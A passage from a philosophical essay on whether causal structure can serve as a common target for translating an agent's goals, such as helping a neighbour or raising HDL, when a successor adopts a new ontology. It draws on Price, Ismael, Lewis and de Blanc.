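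Ismael's condition for causal goals is that we can describe the frame in terms of the structure all viewpoints share. Price similarly says that we can extend a concept that depends on the speaker's situation to remote circumstances without ambiguity only as far as we can map the relevant part of our situation into those circumstances. He uses this condition to challenge people who want a more objective account of causation, but a translator can also use it to identify what to carry across.

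The frame must also specify a time. Ismael points out that an agent's viewpoint changes during its life, as events it could once control become part of the past. On Tuesday morning the neighbour can still choose whether to visit the convalescent man that day, but by night the matter is settled. If she values having helped him, the translation should hold fixed what was already settled when she decided, not what is settled when someone looks back.

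This reply deals with the lamp and the bath, but it is seriously limited because the successor can hold the lamp's earlier state fixed only if it has a variable for that state. If its new ontology contains nothing that corresponds to lamps, it has to translate the variables before it can translate the frame, and causal structure was supposed to help translate the variables. An agent that moves from classical to quantum physics has to find a formula for converting its variables, which the two plumbers had from the beginning.

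De Blanc's corridor agent avoids this circularity because "left" and "right" are signals it sends to its body, not part of either ontology. These signals stay the same when the agent replaces its model, so it can use them to match old states with new ones. In this case, an agent's actions bias its causal model but also give it a fixed reference for translating between models.

### Fixing the reference to the original valuer

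We could also tie causal words to the powers of the agent whose values we are translating. "Helping" would then mean whatever counted as helping given what that agent could do, and every successor would have to use the word in the same way. Menzies and Price considered this move, called rigidifying, for causation, and it faces the objection they took from Lewis. In *Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis (1989) defines a value, roughly, as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, and then asks who "we" are. People with other dispositions could rigidify on their own dispositions with equal justification.

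The objection is weaker here than against a theory of what is valuable. A translator's job is to preserve the original agent's values, whether or not they are better than anyone else's, so favouring that agent is no more arbitrary than favouring the author when translating a book.

However, the agent may not want its own limitations preserved. In the simplified cholesterol model of Jørgensen and colleagues, a doctor can raise cholesterol only with a food that adds equal amounts of LDL and HDL, so each extra unit of total cholesterol raises the heart disease score by 0.5. Suppose she wants never to bring about heart disease, and we define "bring about" by what she could do at that point. Then a new drug appears that raises only HDL. It still adds to total cholesterol, so by the old standard each unit counts as a harm of 0.5, although it lowers the score by 1. The translated value would therefore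 forbid a treatment that the doctor would welcome.

She meant "bring about" to cover whatever treatments turn out to do, including treatments she had never heard of. The better translation keeps her concern for patients' hearts and lets the causal model improve. But if successors are free to revise the causal part, we again have to ask what keeps their revisions in line with what she meant. As long as they share her orientation in time and can test treatments on the same patients, the results of those tests will do much to keep the revisions in line.

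### Goals about states and goals about doing

Many goals concern how things are, whatever brought them about. An agent with such a goal needs to predict the effects of its actions, which it can do with its current model. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) explains when this requires no special causal machinery. If the agent's predictions take account of its own action and the full state of the environment, and nothing hidden influences both the action and the outcome, then the probability of the outcome given the action equals its probability under an intervention. With enough data on the relevant actions and states, an ordinary predictive model will learn the effects of those actions. Such an agent can want the lamp to be on, and bring that about, without sharing a causal structure with its predecessor.

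This protects goals about states from a change of orientation, but not from a missing variable. The goal that q be 1 is also about a state, and it disappeared when the agent's states stopped recording q. So knowing whether a goal mentions causes is not enough to know everything that could go wrong with it.

For some goals about doing something, dependence on a standpoint seems to be part of what the person wants. Suppose the neighbour wants to be the one who cheers the man up. Translating this as "someone cheers him up" would make the goal more impersonal and the translation less accurate. If causation depends on a standpoint in the way "here" and "now" do, as Price thinks, a person can have a goal that involves causation without being confused.

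A goal that depends on a standpoint becomes ambiguous when it is transferred to another agent. Suppose the neighbour buys a household robot and gives it her values, including the wish that "I" should help the man. One afternoon the robot visits him and cheers him up while she stays at home. The afternoon scores 1 if "I" now refers to the robot and 0 if it still refers to her. Every causal fact is the same under both readings, so even a causal structure common to all possible agents would not determine which one is right.

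### How much each difference matters in one environment

Differences in temporal orientation hardly matter for agents that share an environment. An argument against causal translation that relied on these differences would apply only to agents from regions where entropy decreases toward what we call the future.

Differences in available actions matter more, though less than the example of the box suggests. Learning more does not typically cause an agent to lose a button. Yiu and colleagues argue that an agent that learns an accurate causal model necessarily gains "empowerment", a measure of how closely its outcomes depend on its actions. If they are right, better models usually bring more control. If the observations stay the same, extra actions can split states but not merge them, so the agent can evaluate each new state by the old state that contains it.

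The same fact applies to two agents with overlapping powers. If one can swap p with q and the other can swap p with r, neither agent's four states can express all of the other's goals. But a joint model with eight states can express both agents' goals exactly, because each of its states lies inside one state of each agent's model. A model that allowed every physically possible action would be a common target for all agents with goals about states, but it would be too detailed for any of them to use. A joint model for two particular agents may be small enough to build.

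Agents can also represent interventions they can't perform, as people do when they say that the moon causes the tides. *Outcome-Aware Agents* explains that this is possible when each variable has its own mechanism and an action replaces only the mechanism of its target. An agent can then predict the effect of a new combination of interventions from mechanisms it learned separately. An agent with this kind of modular model depends much less on the actions it can perform than one that only records what followed each action.

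Agents sometimes change the causal facts. Yiu and colleagues give the example of a car's accelerator pedal, whose connection with the car's movement did not exist until people built it. But this is a change in the world that any adequate model should include, whoever made the car. It does not support the claim that causal structure varies from one modeller to another.

The choice of variables is the hardest of the three differences to deal with, because an ontological crisis is by definition a change in what the model's variables stand for. The world does restrict the choice. Milburn and colleagues call a system partially open if the interactions inside it are much stronger than its interactions with anything outside. Whether a system qualifies depends on the physics and the scale. A lamp and its wiring meet the condition better than half the lamp and a passing cloud. Evans says that agents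 group physical details so that the resulting variables have the right sort of functional relations to one another, and an agent cannot give a bad grouping those relations just by choosing it. *Phenomenological Causality* leaves open what makes some actions more elementary than others, but proposes, as a modest test, that different ways of drawing the boundary between the system and the agents acting on it should give consistent answers.

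These restrictions weaken the third premise because they rule out most sets of variables without reference to anyone's preferences, but more than one set remains. Both descriptions of the bath seem acceptable, and a psychologist and a chemist can describe the same patient in different terms without either being wrong. This is harmless if the successor can use both descriptions or convert one into the other. The danger is that the successor will have an acceptable set of variables in which nothing corresponds to what the old agent valued.

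So the argument succeeds if a canonical target has to work for every possible modeller without any other way of matching variables. It leaves open a more modest proposal, in which an agent first matches some variables by other means and then uses causal structure to translate the goals that involve them. Rival targets also face the matching problem, since natural latents depend on a prior division of the world into parts.

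### Whether Russell's doubts add anything

Only one of the conclusions people draw from Russell, that nothing causes anything, would mean that goals about helping refer to nothing. If causation is real but not fundamental, his arguments add little to the case against using it as a target. Whether something is fundamental is a separate question from whether it is the same for everyone. Temperature is the same for everyone but isn't fundamental, and velocity appears in the basic equations of mechanics even though its value depends on the frame of reference.

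Russell's arguments rule out one objection to the third premise. If the fundamental laws contained causal arrows between fundamental variables, they would determine a single correct causal structure, and anyone who used another would be mistaken. Without such arrows, anyone who thinks the world makes some models better than others has to appeal to something else, such as the rise of entropy or the relative strength of interactions. These are also facts about the world, so the third premise doesn't follow from the absence of causes in the laws.

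An agent that values helping and adopts a more fundamental model would need to work out which physical processes count as visits and good spirits, just as de Blanc's heating agent would need to work out which quantum states count as warm. It would also need to keep the information about surroundings and separate mechanisms that the equations of motion for the whole system omit. If it kept only the equations, it could predict the man's mood perfectly and still be unable to tell whether anyone had helped him.
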